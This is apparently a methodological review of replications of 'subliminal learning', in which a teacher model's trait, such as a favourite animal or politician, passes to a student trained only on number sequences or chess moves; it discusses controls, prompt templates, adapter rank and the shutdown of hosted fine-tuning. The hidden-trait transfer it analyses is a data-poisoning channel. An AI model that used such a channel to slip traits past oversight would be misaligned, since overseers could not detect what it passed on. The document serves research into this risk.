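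The follow-up supports the researcher's conclusion much better than the original null result, because it shows that the method can detect transfer and that the effect grows with the prompt's influence on personality. It also fits Blank and colleagues' view that students learn a prompt to the extent that it acts like a steering vector. But it does not settle the original question, because telling owl from eagle takes one bit of information and the eight identifiers together contain 976 bits. Testing passwords of increasing length, starting with the single letter the commenter proposed, would show where transfer stops. The researcher also warned that some Alpaca texts may be about animals or numbers, and had not checked whether the effect crosses between different base models, so part of the effect may be ordinary distillation.

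A useful positive control has to share the model, loss, training data and scoring of the run it supports. It should also be of similar difficulty, because a strong preference may transfer under a procedure that is too weak for the trait under test. Checking the teacher before training any student also helps. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* plots how strongly a trait appears in behaviour against steering strength. Steering towards "panicked" had no effect on behaviour, and the post suggests leaving that trait out. If it had been kept, a null result in the student would have been uninformative, because the teacher didn't show the trait either.

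Passing the control can be ambiguous too. One commenter under Cloud and colleagues' forum post reran the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano and asked for the model's favourite animal in one lowercase word. The probability of "owl" as the first token rose from 66% to 93%. It also rose from outside the top 20 tokens to about 1% when the commenter asked for the *least* favourite animal, and to 1.5% for any three-letter word. The commenter could not tell whether the student now preferred owls or was just more likely to produce the word. The much smaller increases on the last two questions suggest a real preference, but the comparison is possible only because the commenter asked those questions as well.

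### Two sets of figures for one paper

A description can also change between versions of the same paper. The conference page for *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* and the paper's August 2026 text have the same abstract, word for word, except for two numbers. These give the factor by which random noise in the models' weights strengthens transfer:

| Version | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
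| Conference page | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| August 2026 text | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The noise experiment tests whether transfer depends on meaningful associations or on accidental structure in the weights. For each weight matrix W, Hadley and Gultepe computed

W + σ · std(W) · ε,

where std(W) is the spread of the matrix's own entries and ε is a fresh random number for each entry, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, the strongest noise at which the models still followed instructions, and left Llama's attention weights untouched. The same noisy copy then served as the starting point for both teacher and student. If transfer relied on learned associations between animals and numbers, noise should weaken it. In both versions noise strengthened it, so the direction of the result survives.

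In the August text, the additional transfer fell from 170% to 90% in Gemma and from 80% to 30% in Llama. The lower figures also appear in the introduction and results, so a misprint in the abstract is unlikely. The text gives no reason for the change. The authors may have added seeds, corrected an error or retuned the training.

Retuning alone could change the factor a lot, because the factor is a ratio. If a student's preference for the target animal rises from 5% to 50% without noise and from 5% to 90% with it, the factor is 85/45, or about 1.9. If better settings lift the student without noise to 70%, the factor cannot exceed 95/65, or about 1.5, even if the student with noise names the animal every time. This limit is a concern for Llama, whose students of prompted teachers chose the target in almost 100% of answers without noise.

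If a replicator now measures a factor of 1.9 in Gemma, the result matches the August text exactly but is far below the figure on the conference page, so whether the replication succeeded depends on which version it set out to test. The replication report should therefore give the paper's version and date, the figure being tested and the code revision. It should also state whether the teacher was prompted or steered, because the abstract gives a single factor for each model while the experiments include both kinds.

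The August text also leaves the teacher's prompt unclear. The template in its appendix has the animal's name where the original owl prompt has the word "animal", so for owls it reads "Owls are your favorite owls." This may be a slip in the appendix, or the teachers may have received that sentence. Hadley and Gultepe have released their code, which should show which prompt was used if the replicator checks the revision that produced the published figures.

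## Direct reruns on open models and the loss of the original hosted models

A transfer experiment with a clear description and working code is easy to repeat as long as its models are still available. In 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues at the University of Zurich reran the animal experiment with Cloud and colleagues' code, using only models with published weights. But the best-known results came from GPT-4.1 nano, and by then OpenAI was withdrawing both that model and the service used to train the student models.

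### The animal experiment in Qwen

The Zurich group reran the experiment behind one figure in the *Nature* version of the original paper. The figure shows how often Qwen2.5-7B names each of ten animals: dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. For each animal, the group compared the untrained model, a control student and a student of the teacher with a preference for that animal, then did the same in Gemma-3-4B. They did not rerun the original experiments on misalignment or those in which the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

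The group found the original code well documented and had to change little, so they could spend their effort "on extensions rather than on reconstruction". The whole project took about 1,094 runs, each of which generated data, trained a student and tested it. The runs used 518 GPU-hours on RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, or about 28 minutes each. With up to seven cards working at once, the computing could have taken little more than three days, so computing time is a poor reason to skip a rerun at this model size.

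The results confirmed the general pattern in Qwen. The effects for eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than in the original. This could be due to the new number sequences, since all five students for each animal shared one data set.

The difference for "dragon" is more informative. The group reports a higher baseline for it, so the untrained model presumably already named dragons more often than in the original. Training cannot explain such a gap, and chance cannot either, because with 5,000 answers a true rate of 10% has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. The likelier causes are a different copy of the checkpoint, a changed chat template or default system prompt, or a newer software library. The group did not trace the cause. Testing the untrained model takes minutes, so a replicator can compare baselines and look for setup differences before training any students.

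In Qwen, the elephant, dog and tiger students did not follow the pattern and named their target *less* often than the control student did. This may be because training changed how the students answered as well as what they preferred. The group used another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort the answers into valid ones, refusals and a mixed category for everything else. About 99% of answers were valid in the untrained Qwen model and the control students, but only about 50% in the students of animal-loving teachers. If a student's preferences stay the same but it gives half as many valid answers, an animal that it used to name in 10% of answers falls to 5%, and the measure shows a negative effect.

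The mixed category makes this hard to check. It includes answers that name no animal, such as the "Qwen" replies that Feng and colleagues observed, which lower the measured rate. It also includes answers that express the preference in the wrong format, which can still count towards the rate because the scoring looks for the animal's name anywhere in the reply. Only the raw answers show which kind was more common for the elephant, dog and tiger.

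The most useful comparison for these three animals would have been a control from the original study, in which students trained on *other* animals' numbers. The original figure includes a bar for this control, but the legend omits it. Partly because of this omission, the Zurich group did not reproduce the condition, guessing that the values were near zero for most animals. The ordinary control student kept answering properly, so comparing against it cannot distinguish a dislike of elephants from a general disruption of answers. A student that learned from a panda-loving teacher would probably show the same disruption without any push towards or away from elephants.

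The Zurich paper is slightly inconsistent about its filtering. Its summary of the pipeline describes a filter that removes explicit and subtle references to the trait, while its appendix describes only a check of the number format.

### Politicians, chess moves and shorter numbers

After confirming the animal result, the group tried other traits. The original paper gives no protocol for choosing traits beyond its animals and trees, so they devised their own. They asked the models for favourite actors and politicians, then picked two names from the most frequent answers, two from the middle and two from the rarest, spreading the choices over North America, Europe and Asia. They acknowledge that this involved their own judgement.

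Politicians showed a significantly larger effect than animals. Actors also showed a larger effect than animals, but the difference was not significant. The result for politicians may be partly due to the selection rule, which deliberately included rare names, because the group measured effects as odds ratios, and these can become very large when the starting rate is tiny.

Some individual effects are still large. Qwen's control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Fewer refusals explain almost none of this difference. The untrained model and the control students refused 20% to 25% of the questions about politicians, and the trait students refused less often. But if the control student had never refused, and had divided the extra answers in proportion to its existing preferences, it would still have named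 Trump only about 0.08% of the time.

The group then had the teacher continue chess openings instead of number sequences, writing up to ten further moves in standard notation. Transfer still occurred but was significantly weaker than with numbers, and the difference was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma. The filter checked the notation but not whether the moves were legal, and in early tests even a normally prompted model rarely produced a fully legal continuation. The group suggests that illegal moves added noise.

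The weaker effect may also come from the lower variety of the requests rather than from chess itself. The openings came from a public database of about 3,800 lines. If the group drew evenly from it, a teacher that produced 30,000 completions would have received each opening about eight times, whereas number requests rarely repeat.

The digit experiment isolates one setting much better, because the group restricted the numbers to two digits or to one and kept everything else in the Qwen animal experiment fixed. Transfer grew stronger as the numbers became shorter, for every animal except the panda. The group had expected it to weaken, because shorter numbers leave the teacher less room to encode a preference.

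By a rough calculation, the numbers probably had enough capacity to carry the signal. Ten numbers between 0 and 999 can carry at most 10 × log₂ 1000, or about 100 bits, and ten single digits about 33 bits. Picking one animal out of ten takes only about 3.3 bits, and the student trains on 10,000 replies. The group suggests that short numbers concentrate the signal in fewer distinct tokens, but this depends on the tokenizer. One that gives every digit its own token uses the same ten digit tokens for long and short numbers. Whatever the reason, changing "three digits" to "one digit" in the request seems trivial but alters the size of the effect.

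The group also searched for the signal in the numbers themselves. The numbers the panda teacher produced most often, such as 123 and 678, were also the control's most common. A simple classifier for distinguishing trait sequences from control sequences reached an AUC of 0.53. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random trait sequence above a random control sequence, so guessing would score 0.50. The group concludes that the two sets are not meaningfully separable.

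That is fair for single sequences, but a student trains on thousands of them. If the 0.53 is real and the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the average scores of the two sets differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. The mean of 10,000 scores has a standard deviation 100 times smaller than that of a single score, so the means of two sets of that size would lie about 11 of these smaller standard deviations apart. Two data sets can therefore differ clearly even when their individual sequences look the same, and a later analyst needs the complete sets to check.

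Ministral-8B, the added model, showed almost no effect for any trait in either task, and its proportions of valid answers and refusals hardly changed. The group suspects that the model's later training, its instruction template or the course of its optimisation might be responsible. The group trained all three models with identical settings, which keeps the comparison simple but doesn't show whether Ministral needs a different learning rate or adapter rank. Like the first password experiment, this test lacks a positive control, because no trait has been shown to transfer in Ministral under any settings. This evidence is therefore too weak to support the group's remark that the result "suggests the vulnerability may be avoidable".

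### What OpenAI controlled in the original experiments

The Zurich group could rerun the Qwen experiment because anyone can download Qwen's weights and train them. OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 nano on its own servers, so Cloud and colleagues submitted training examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They could prompt the resulting student model but not inspect its weights.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the procedure behind this service. Even with the training file and every setting the customer chose, a replicator would not know, for example, whether the service changed all the weights or only an adapter. The GPT-4.1 nano results therefore cannot settle Nief and colleagues' claim that transfer is a by-product of LoRA. A hosted service may also express its settings relative to hidden values. If a customer chooses a learning-rate multiplier *m* and the company applies it to an undisclosed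 rate η₀, the actual learning rate is mη₀, but the customer can report only *m*.

The control student partly makes up for the training procedure being hidden. If the owl student and the control student went through the same procedure, the procedure alone cannot explain why only one of them came to prefer owls. This argument requires that OpenAI did not change the service between the two jobs, and hosted models can change under a fixed name. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced a fix to how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images and recommended that customers rerun their evaluations. Researchers can make such a change a less likely explanation by training the two students close together in time and reporting the dates.

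If the owl effect differs in size between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen, the cause could be the weights, the training procedure or both.

### The withdrawal of fine-tuning

OpenAI ended access in stages, closing the fine-tuning service and, over an overlapping period, shutting down the models it could fine-tune. The dates below come from the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and the version it published in November.

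| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces the shutdown of GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions |
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lose the right to train new ones |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces the shutdown of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
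| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose the right to train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for the four models announced in October, with their fine-tuned versions |

The October removal very likely happened on schedule. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), published four days later, reported that OpenAI had taken a group of old models offline on 23 October, and named versions of GPT-4 and o1. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) adds o3-mini and o4-mini, which were in the same batch as GPT-4.1 nano. The community tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-4.1 nano as having ended that day, although its entry may only repeat OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the batch, and a postponed model would still be there with a new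 date. None of these sources describes a failed request to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano model, which would be direct evidence of the removal.

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the other three models. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and it gives no reason on the page for the shorter period. A research group that plans a follow-up around the standard notice period could therefore have half the time it expected.

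### Whether fine-tuning was "no longer available"

van der Weijden and colleagues explain their choice of open models by writing that the original GPT-4.1 fine-tuning is "no longer available". As a statement about every customer, this was wrong when their paper appeared in September 2026. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quoted an email from OpenAI that let active customers continue training until 6 January 2027. In July, a user in another thread, *Deprecation notice*, observed that it was still possible to train GPT-4.1 nano.

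For many research groups, though, the statement was correct. Teams that had never used the service lost the ability to start fine-tuning jobs on 7 May, and those that had fine-tuned models in 2025 and then left them idle lost it on 2 July. The July rule could have shut out even the original authors if they had stopped querying their student models. The Zurich group does not report its own status with OpenAI, but if it was new to the service, it could not have started a job that summer. An active customer who began a rerun in September would have had until 23 October to train and query GPT-4.1 nano students.

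A methods section could avoid the ambiguity by stating that OpenAI does not accept fine-tuning jobs from the group's organisation and giving the date the group checked. It should also name the exact model, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano have shutdown dates almost three months apart. The Zurich paper refers to GPT-4.1, while the main number experiment used GPT-4.1 nano.

OpenAI added to the confusion by writing that fine-tuned models would keep running until their base model "is deprecated", because its page defines a model as deprecated once the company *announces* its retirement. By that definition, student models built on GPT-4.1 nano should have stopped working on 22 April. A forum user in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* took the phrase to mean the later shutdown. OpenAI's November page supports this reading, since it puts fine-tuned versions on the same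 shutdown schedule as their base models.

Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, with separate retirement dates. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) stated that training for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano would continue until Microsoft retired the base models, and that trained models would run for another year. Microsoft later scheduled GPT-4.1 training to end no earlier than 14 April 2027 and deployments to end on 14 October 2027. A group with access to the service might still be able to repeat some of the original experiments, although Microsoft limited its GPT-4o extension to existing customers and may do the same for GPT-4.1. Such a rerun would use the same dated model, but outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's service trains it as OpenAI's did.

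Moving the experiment to a newer OpenAI model is not practical. In May, a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that GPT-4.1 variants were the only models left for supervised fine-tuning, which the owl experiment needs. In July, a user in the *Deprecation notice* thread posted a list that also marked two GPT-4o models as open to fine-tuning. None of these models will be available after 14 January 2027.

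Newer models also limit what researchers can measure. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom sampling temperature or return log probabilities. Without log probabilities, researchers could not use it to repeat a forum commenter's test, which measured the probability of "owl" in GPT-4.1 nano.

### What the GPT-4.1 nano results still support

The shutdown does not weaken the original figures as evidence that number sequences changed the stated preferences of one hosted model in 2025. But it makes new doubts harder to resolve, because nobody can ask the old students new questions or use OpenAI's service to train a new one with an extra control. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few replicators could count on that.

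Part of the evidence now has to come from other models. The Qwen rerun makes the GPT-4.1 nano result more believable, since the same code produces the same kind of effect in a model that anyone can examine. It does less to rule out an error in that code, because both experiments would share it. Tang and colleagues' experiments on Pythia and OLMo do more to rule out such an error, because they used different teachers and a different measure. The forum commenter's test is also valuable because it was an outside check on GPT-4.1 nano itself, made while the model was available.

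None of these reruns can confirm the exact size of the original effect. An owl rate measured in Qwen is weak evidence of the correct rate in GPT-4.1 nano, because the starting preferences, weights and training procedure all differ. If a later study uses the original percentage as a benchmark, for instance to claim that a new filter removes most of the effect, it should measure its own unfiltered baseline on its own model.

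The transfer that Cloud and colleagues sometimes saw between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is even harder to verify. Outsiders could never check whether the two models share starting weights, and since the shutdown they cannot repeat the experiment on OpenAI's service. Unless OpenAI releases information about the models' origins, this result can only suggest a hypothesis to test on open models.

### What authors can save before a shutdown

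The training data are the easiest thing to preserve. Authors can publish all 30,000 completions from each teacher, including those the filter rejected, along with the requests and the control data. Other groups can then apply a stricter filter, search for hidden references or test whether complete data sets differ where single sequences do not. But the data are not enough to repeat the experiment without the original model. Training Qwen on GPT-4.1 nano's numbers would probably not make it prefer owls, because number sequences transfer traits poorly between different base models.

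The students' raw answers should be preserved with the same care, because after a shutdown they are the only remaining record of how the students behaved. The Zurich group measured the fall in valid answers by having Llama-3.1-8B classify the replies, which nobody could do with only a table of percentages. Even about 5.5 million replies, from 1,094 students giving 5,000 answers each, would take up well under a gigabyte if most were a few words long. Each answer should be stored with the exact question, system prompt, sampling settings and date.

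Authors can also collect more data than their paper needs while the model still runs. They can ask extra questions like the forum commenter's, set ordinary tasks that have nothing to do with animals, and save token probabilities wherever the service returns them. A broad set of saved answers is more likely to cover the questions that later critics raise. Waiting until the announced date is risky because hosted students can fail earlier. Users in *All GPT-4.1-nano Fine-Tuned Models Returning “Model Not Found” Since Today* lost access to their models until OpenAI repaired a fault.

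The provider's account pages are a poor archive. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and stored prompt objects to shut down on 30 November 2026, so any system prompts or test results kept only there would be lost. Authors should download the record of each training job, including the settings the service chose by default. They should also record the dated model name, such as gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14, because a short name like gpt-4.1-nano doesn't specify which version was used.

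The most useful safeguard is for the original authors to repeat the experiment on an open model with the same code. Without Cloud and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the Zurich group would have had no original figure to compare with their own. Authors can also publish the trained students, so that anyone who doubts a result can test the original students without training new ones. A rank-8 adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model contains about 20 million numbers, which take up roughly 40 megabytes at 16 bits each.

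## Experiments that change only the system prompt

Anyone who downloads a published student model must choose a system prompt to put before the question about its favourite animal. Nief and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students under one system prompt, on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for an animal, then questioned the same students under other system prompts. The weights and questions stayed the same, so any difference in a student's results comes from the system prompt used in evaluation.

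The main experiment used three prompts. The first was Qwen's default, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The second replaced the two names with "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI", and the third was an empty string. The group tested all nine pairings of training and evaluation prompt for four animals, at adapter ranks from 2 to 256.

### One student with three results

The cat students with a rank-8 adapter, trained under the default prompt, gave these results:

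| Evaluation prompt | Answers that name a cat |
|---|---|
| Default Qwen | 39.0% |
| Empty | 2.6% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% |

In the paper, the untrained model's rate for cats is 9.5%. A group that evaluated only under the default prompt would report that the preference had quadrupled. If it used only an empty prompt, it would report a failed replication, and if it used only the ChatGPT prompt, it might conclude that training had reduced the model's preference for cats.

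The phrase "no system prompt" could describe either the first row or the second, and the two rates differ by a factor of 15.

Owls and eagles followed the same pattern. The owl rate fell from 10.9% under the default prompt to 1.0% under the empty prompt and 1.8% under the ChatGPT prompt. For eagles, the rates were 22.8%, 8.7% and 12.5%. The wolf rate fell only from 20.8% under the default prompt to 18.8% under the ChatGPT prompt, but wolves are much less of an exception when compared with the baselines discussed below.

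### How a default prompt enters unseen

*Key Concepts*, in Qwen's documentation, states that the system message defaults to the sentence about Alibaba Cloud. The code that inserts this sentence appears in *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a change by MLX Community, a group that repackages models, to make its copy match Qwen's own file. In an ordinary conversation, the template copies the first message into the system turn if it is a system message, and otherwise writes the default sentence there.

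The check concerns only whether a system message exists, not whether it contains anything. An empty message therefore counts, and the model receives a system turn with nothing between its opening and closing markers. Applied to the owl experiment, the rule gives the following:

| Stage | System message supplied | What Qwen2.5 receives in the system turn |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher generates numbers | Owl prompt | Owl prompt, without the default |
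| Control model generates numbers | None | Default sentence |
| Student trains | None | Default sentence |
| Evaluation | None | Default sentence |
| Evaluation | Empty string | Nothing |

The first two rows show a flaw that is easy to introduce into a control. The owl prompt *replaces* the default sentence, so the teachers differ in two ways: only the owl teacher was told to love owls, and only the control teacher was told that it is Qwen. van der Weijden and colleagues describe their control data as coming from an "unprompted" model, so it is unclear whether the default sentence was present. Giving the control teacher a neutral system message avoids the problem, because both teachers then run without the default.

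The same code can also give different results on another model. Qwen3 has no default system message, unlike Qwen2.5 and many other models, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* notes. A replicator who moves an unchanged script from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 without supplying a system message therefore removes the identity sentence from student training and evaluation.

Some models have no system turn. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used one of them, Molmo2, and reports that its teachers received their system prompts in the user turn.

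Templates can also change after a model's release. *update tokenizer_config.json* (feihu.hf) edited the template of an existing Qwen model to insert "You are a helpful assistant" whenever the user gave no system message. The earlier template had only formatted the messages it was given. Two groups that downloaded identical weights, one before the edit and one after, could therefore train their students under different prompts.

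Copies can also lag behind the original. MLX Community updated its copy of Qwen2.5 after Qwen fixed a misplaced bracket in the part of the template that handles software tools. That error would not affect the owl experiment, which uses no tools, but it is a reason to check a repackaged model's template as well as its weights.

### No prompt is neutral

An obvious response is to choose one plain prompt and use it for both training and evaluation. Nief and colleagues tried several, including "You are helpful." and a passage of nonsense that begins "The ceiling fan rotates counterclockwise on Tuesdays". They also tried a version of the default with "Claude" and "Anthropic" as the names. With a rank-8 adapter and the same prompt at both stages, students named their target animal at these rates:

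| Prompt | Wolf | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen | 20.8% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| ChatGPT | 97.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude | 65.6% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Empty | 19.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| "You are helpful." | 12.8% | 0.9% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| Nonsense | 10.2% | 1.3% | 39.6% | 16.8% |

Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt, and changing the developer's name accordingly, tripled the wolf rate and almost eliminated the cat rate. Whether a group concludes that the Claude prompt strengthens transfer would therefore depend on which animal it studied. The order of the prompts by transfer rate also depends on adapter rank, so the table does not show which prompt is best, even for a single animal.

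Whether a prompt names an entity such as Qwen or Claude is a poor criterion for choosing prompts. Nief and colleagues suggest that transfer tends to be weak without such a name, and their figures for wolves and cats fit this. At rank 8, however, the nonsense passage produced higher rates than the default prompt for both eagles and owls.

Matching the training and evaluation prompts usually helps, but the table also shows that cat students trained and tested under the ChatGPT prompt named cats in only 0.6% of answers. If a replicator matches the prompts and finds nothing, the trait may still transfer under a different matched prompt.

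Moving the prompt between training and testing does not always weaken transfer, although a strict matching rule implies that it should. In one set of runs, students were trained with the Qwen sentence in the system message and tested with it at the start of the user's message. At rank 8, the cat rate fell from 39.0% to 28.4% and the eagle rate from 22.8% to 17.2%, but the owl rate rose from 10.9% to 46.0% and the wolf rate stayed at about 21%.

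Moving the text the other way, from the user's message in training to the system message at evaluation, gave 38.4% for owls and 23.2% for eagles, but only 9.4% for cats and 10.2% for wolves. So the wording seems to matter more than its position, though position still has an effect.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers moved the sentence into the user's message and supplied no system message. Qwen's template would then have inserted the default as well, so the sentence would have appeared twice, and the training and evaluation prompts would have matched apart from the repetition. The paper's examples of full sequences do not cover these runs, so a replicator would have to guess which version to build.

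### Which tokens activate the preference

To find out why the prompt matters so much, Nief and colleagues looked for where in the text the student's training takes effect. The model processes each token at its own position, so they could switch the adapter on at some positions and off at others.

They started with students that had trained under the default prompt, and tested them under the same prompt:

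1. With the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference for cats or eagles remained.
2. With the adapter off at "Qwen" and on everywhere else, very little remained.
3. With the adapter on at "Qwen" only in the feedforward layers of the first half of the network, the preference again appeared. Feedforward layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions.

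The student had therefore learned to produce a cat signal when it processed the word "Qwen", and later layers carried this signal to the answer. The ChatGPT prompt removed the effect because it did not contain "Qwen", the word at which the adapter had learned to produce the signal.

The researchers also tested whether the signal works without the word "Qwen", which switches it on. They recorded the outputs of the early feedforward layers in a student given the Qwen prompt, then copied them into the untrained model while it processed the ChatGPT prompt. The untrained model then showed the preference, even though "Qwen" was not in its prompt. The copying worked at many positions besides the name but failed at the last token before the answer, probably because attention layers still had to process the signal.

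Transfer also occurs under an empty prompt, where there is no name to respond to. This seems compatible with the account because the chat template's own tokens, such as the markers that open each turn, are still present in both training and evaluation. For students trained under the empty prompt, switching the adapter on only at these tokens restored the preference, and switching it off there removed it. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained and tested students without a chat template.

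These template tokens also appear in the ChatGPT prompt, yet students trained under the default prompt mostly lost their preference when tested with it. The student must therefore share the specific tokens where training placed the signal. When the prompt contains a name, training seems to place the signal mainly on the name.

There is strong evidence that the adapter's action at "Qwen" is sufficient for most of the effect in these students, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. As Nief and colleagues acknowledge, parts of the adapter may interfere with one another, so some smaller set of positions that excludes "Qwen" might also produce the preference.

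*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers independent support. Its experiments added 16 meaningless tokens, either random vocabulary items or emojis, to the student's system prompt during both training and evaluation. If students store the preference at tokens that every conversation shares, adding more such tokens should give them more places to store it. Transfer became much stronger, and it appeared even in two Llama 3 models that had shown very little under the usual procedure.

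This finding suggests that a harmless-looking addition to the system prompt, such as a fixed header, a project name or a row of symbols, could turn a null result into a positive one in a replication.

### One baseline per animal is not enough

Nief and colleagues compare all their results for an animal with a single rate from the untrained model, and they do not state in their tables which evaluation prompt produced it. In their own data, the untrained model appears to name the same animal more often under some prompts than others, so a single rate may not be an adequate baseline.

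Students tested under a prompt that differs from their training prompt provide the useful figures. They show little transfer, so their rates should be close to the model's rates without the trait under the same evaluation prompt. Each animal and evaluation prompt has 16 such rates, one for each combination of two training prompts and eight adapter ranks. The table gives their ranges.

| Animal | Published baseline | Tested under default Qwen | Tested under empty | Tested under ChatGPT |
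|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 8.9% | 0.3–2.6% | 10.7–13.3% | 15.5–19.9% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 0.3–4.4% | 2.1–3.4% | 0.9–1.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 4.6–12.8% | 7.8–8.9% | 9.8–12.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.9–3.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 1.4–2.1% |

For wolves, the three ranges do not overlap. These rates depended heavily on the evaluation prompt and little on a student's training prompt or adapter rank. The simplest explanation is that the ChatGPT prompt itself makes Qwen more likely to name wolves.

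This changes how several results should be interpreted. Under the ChatGPT prompt, the wolf students trained with the default prompt scored 18.8%, and students trained with the empty prompt scored 18.0%, so almost none of the apparent increase over the published baseline depends on having trained with the Qwen sentence. Without the second score, the 18.8% would look like transfer despite the mismatched prompts, because it is twice the baseline.

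For eagles, the choice of baseline reverses the conclusion. Students trained and tested under the ChatGPT prompt named eagles in 5.6% of answers, slightly above the published baseline of 4.7%. The other eagle students named eagles in 11.2% and 12.5% of answers under the same test prompt, so compared with them, matching the training and test prompts roughly halved the rate.

With an empty prompt, transfer for wolves is smaller after the correction but still present. The 19.9% rate is 11 percentage points above the published baseline and about 7 points above the mismatched students. For owls, which Nief and colleagues also count as a confirmed case, the rate was 1.7% against 1.0% for the mismatched students. This difference is too small to be strong evidence without a matching control. The main cat result still holds, because 39.0% is far above every candidate baseline.

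The mismatched students are only a substitute for proper baselines, since they were also trained on data from animal-loving teachers. Testing the untrained model under each prompt would show how much the prompt alone contributes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* did this for two prompts and found almost no difference, with Qwen naming the target in 5% of answers under its default prompt and 4% under an empty one. But these figures are averages over cats, dogs, eagles and owls, so they could hide shifts in opposite directions. They also leave out wolves, the animal for which the prompt seems to matter most.

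Baselines for each prompt do not replace control students. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a model was fine-tuned on data without a preference, its initial probability of showing a trait strongly predicted how unstable that probability became. A prompt that changes the initial probability may therefore also change how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the result.

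The appropriate comparison is with a control student that has the same training prompt *s* and the same evaluation prompt *e*:

T(s, e) = P_trait(s, e) − P_control(s, e).

Here P is the share of answers that name the target animal. The nine combinations of three training prompts and three evaluation prompts require only three control students for each data set and training seed, because each student can answer under all three evaluation prompts. The untrained model should answer under the same evaluation prompts, to show whether a difference in P comes from a rise in the trait student or a fall in the control.

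### What to record about prompts

The most reliable record is the complete text the model received after template formatting, with every control token visible. Authors should save at least one full example each from data generation, student training and evaluation. Data generation needs separate examples for the teacher and the control model, because a default sentence may appear in only one of them. If evaluation uses several prompts, each needs its own example.

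Authors should produce these examples with the programs that ran the experiment. Nief and colleagues, for instance, generated data with vLLM and trained adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT. Formatting a conversation separately for the appendix could hide a difference between the two programs. Saving the token IDs also helps, because a control marker can look correct on the page even when the software has split it into ordinary text.

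The record should state whether the system message was absent, empty or filled, and whether any instructions were in the user's message. It should also include the chat template file or identify the exact revision that contains it, because the model's name doesn't identify which template was used.

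## Experiments that change the adapter and sampling settings

A replicator with the right base model, teacher and prompts still has to choose the adapter's rank, the learning rate, the optimiser and the temperature at which the teacher writes its numbers. Many groups use rank 8, as Cloud and colleagues did for Qwen. Nief and colleagues tested the effect of rank by training students at ten ranks, from 1 to 512, and by fine-tuning all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an "artifact" of LoRA. Later experiments confirm that the settings matter a lot, but they do not confirm that LoRA is necessary.

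### The rank sweep

The sweep used a learning rate of 0.0002 and set α equal to the rank. Students trained and answered under Qwen's default system prompt, and named their target animal at these rates:

| Rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
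| 16 | 29.8% | 19.9% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% | 46.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% | 37.1% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.1% | 22.0% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

For all four animals, transfer rises with rank and then falls, with some irregularities, but the peak comes at very different ranks. A group that compared only ranks 8 and 128 would conclude from cats that a higher rank eliminates transfer, and from eagles that it triples transfer. Dolphins showed no transfer at any rank, and no animal showed it under full fine-tuning.

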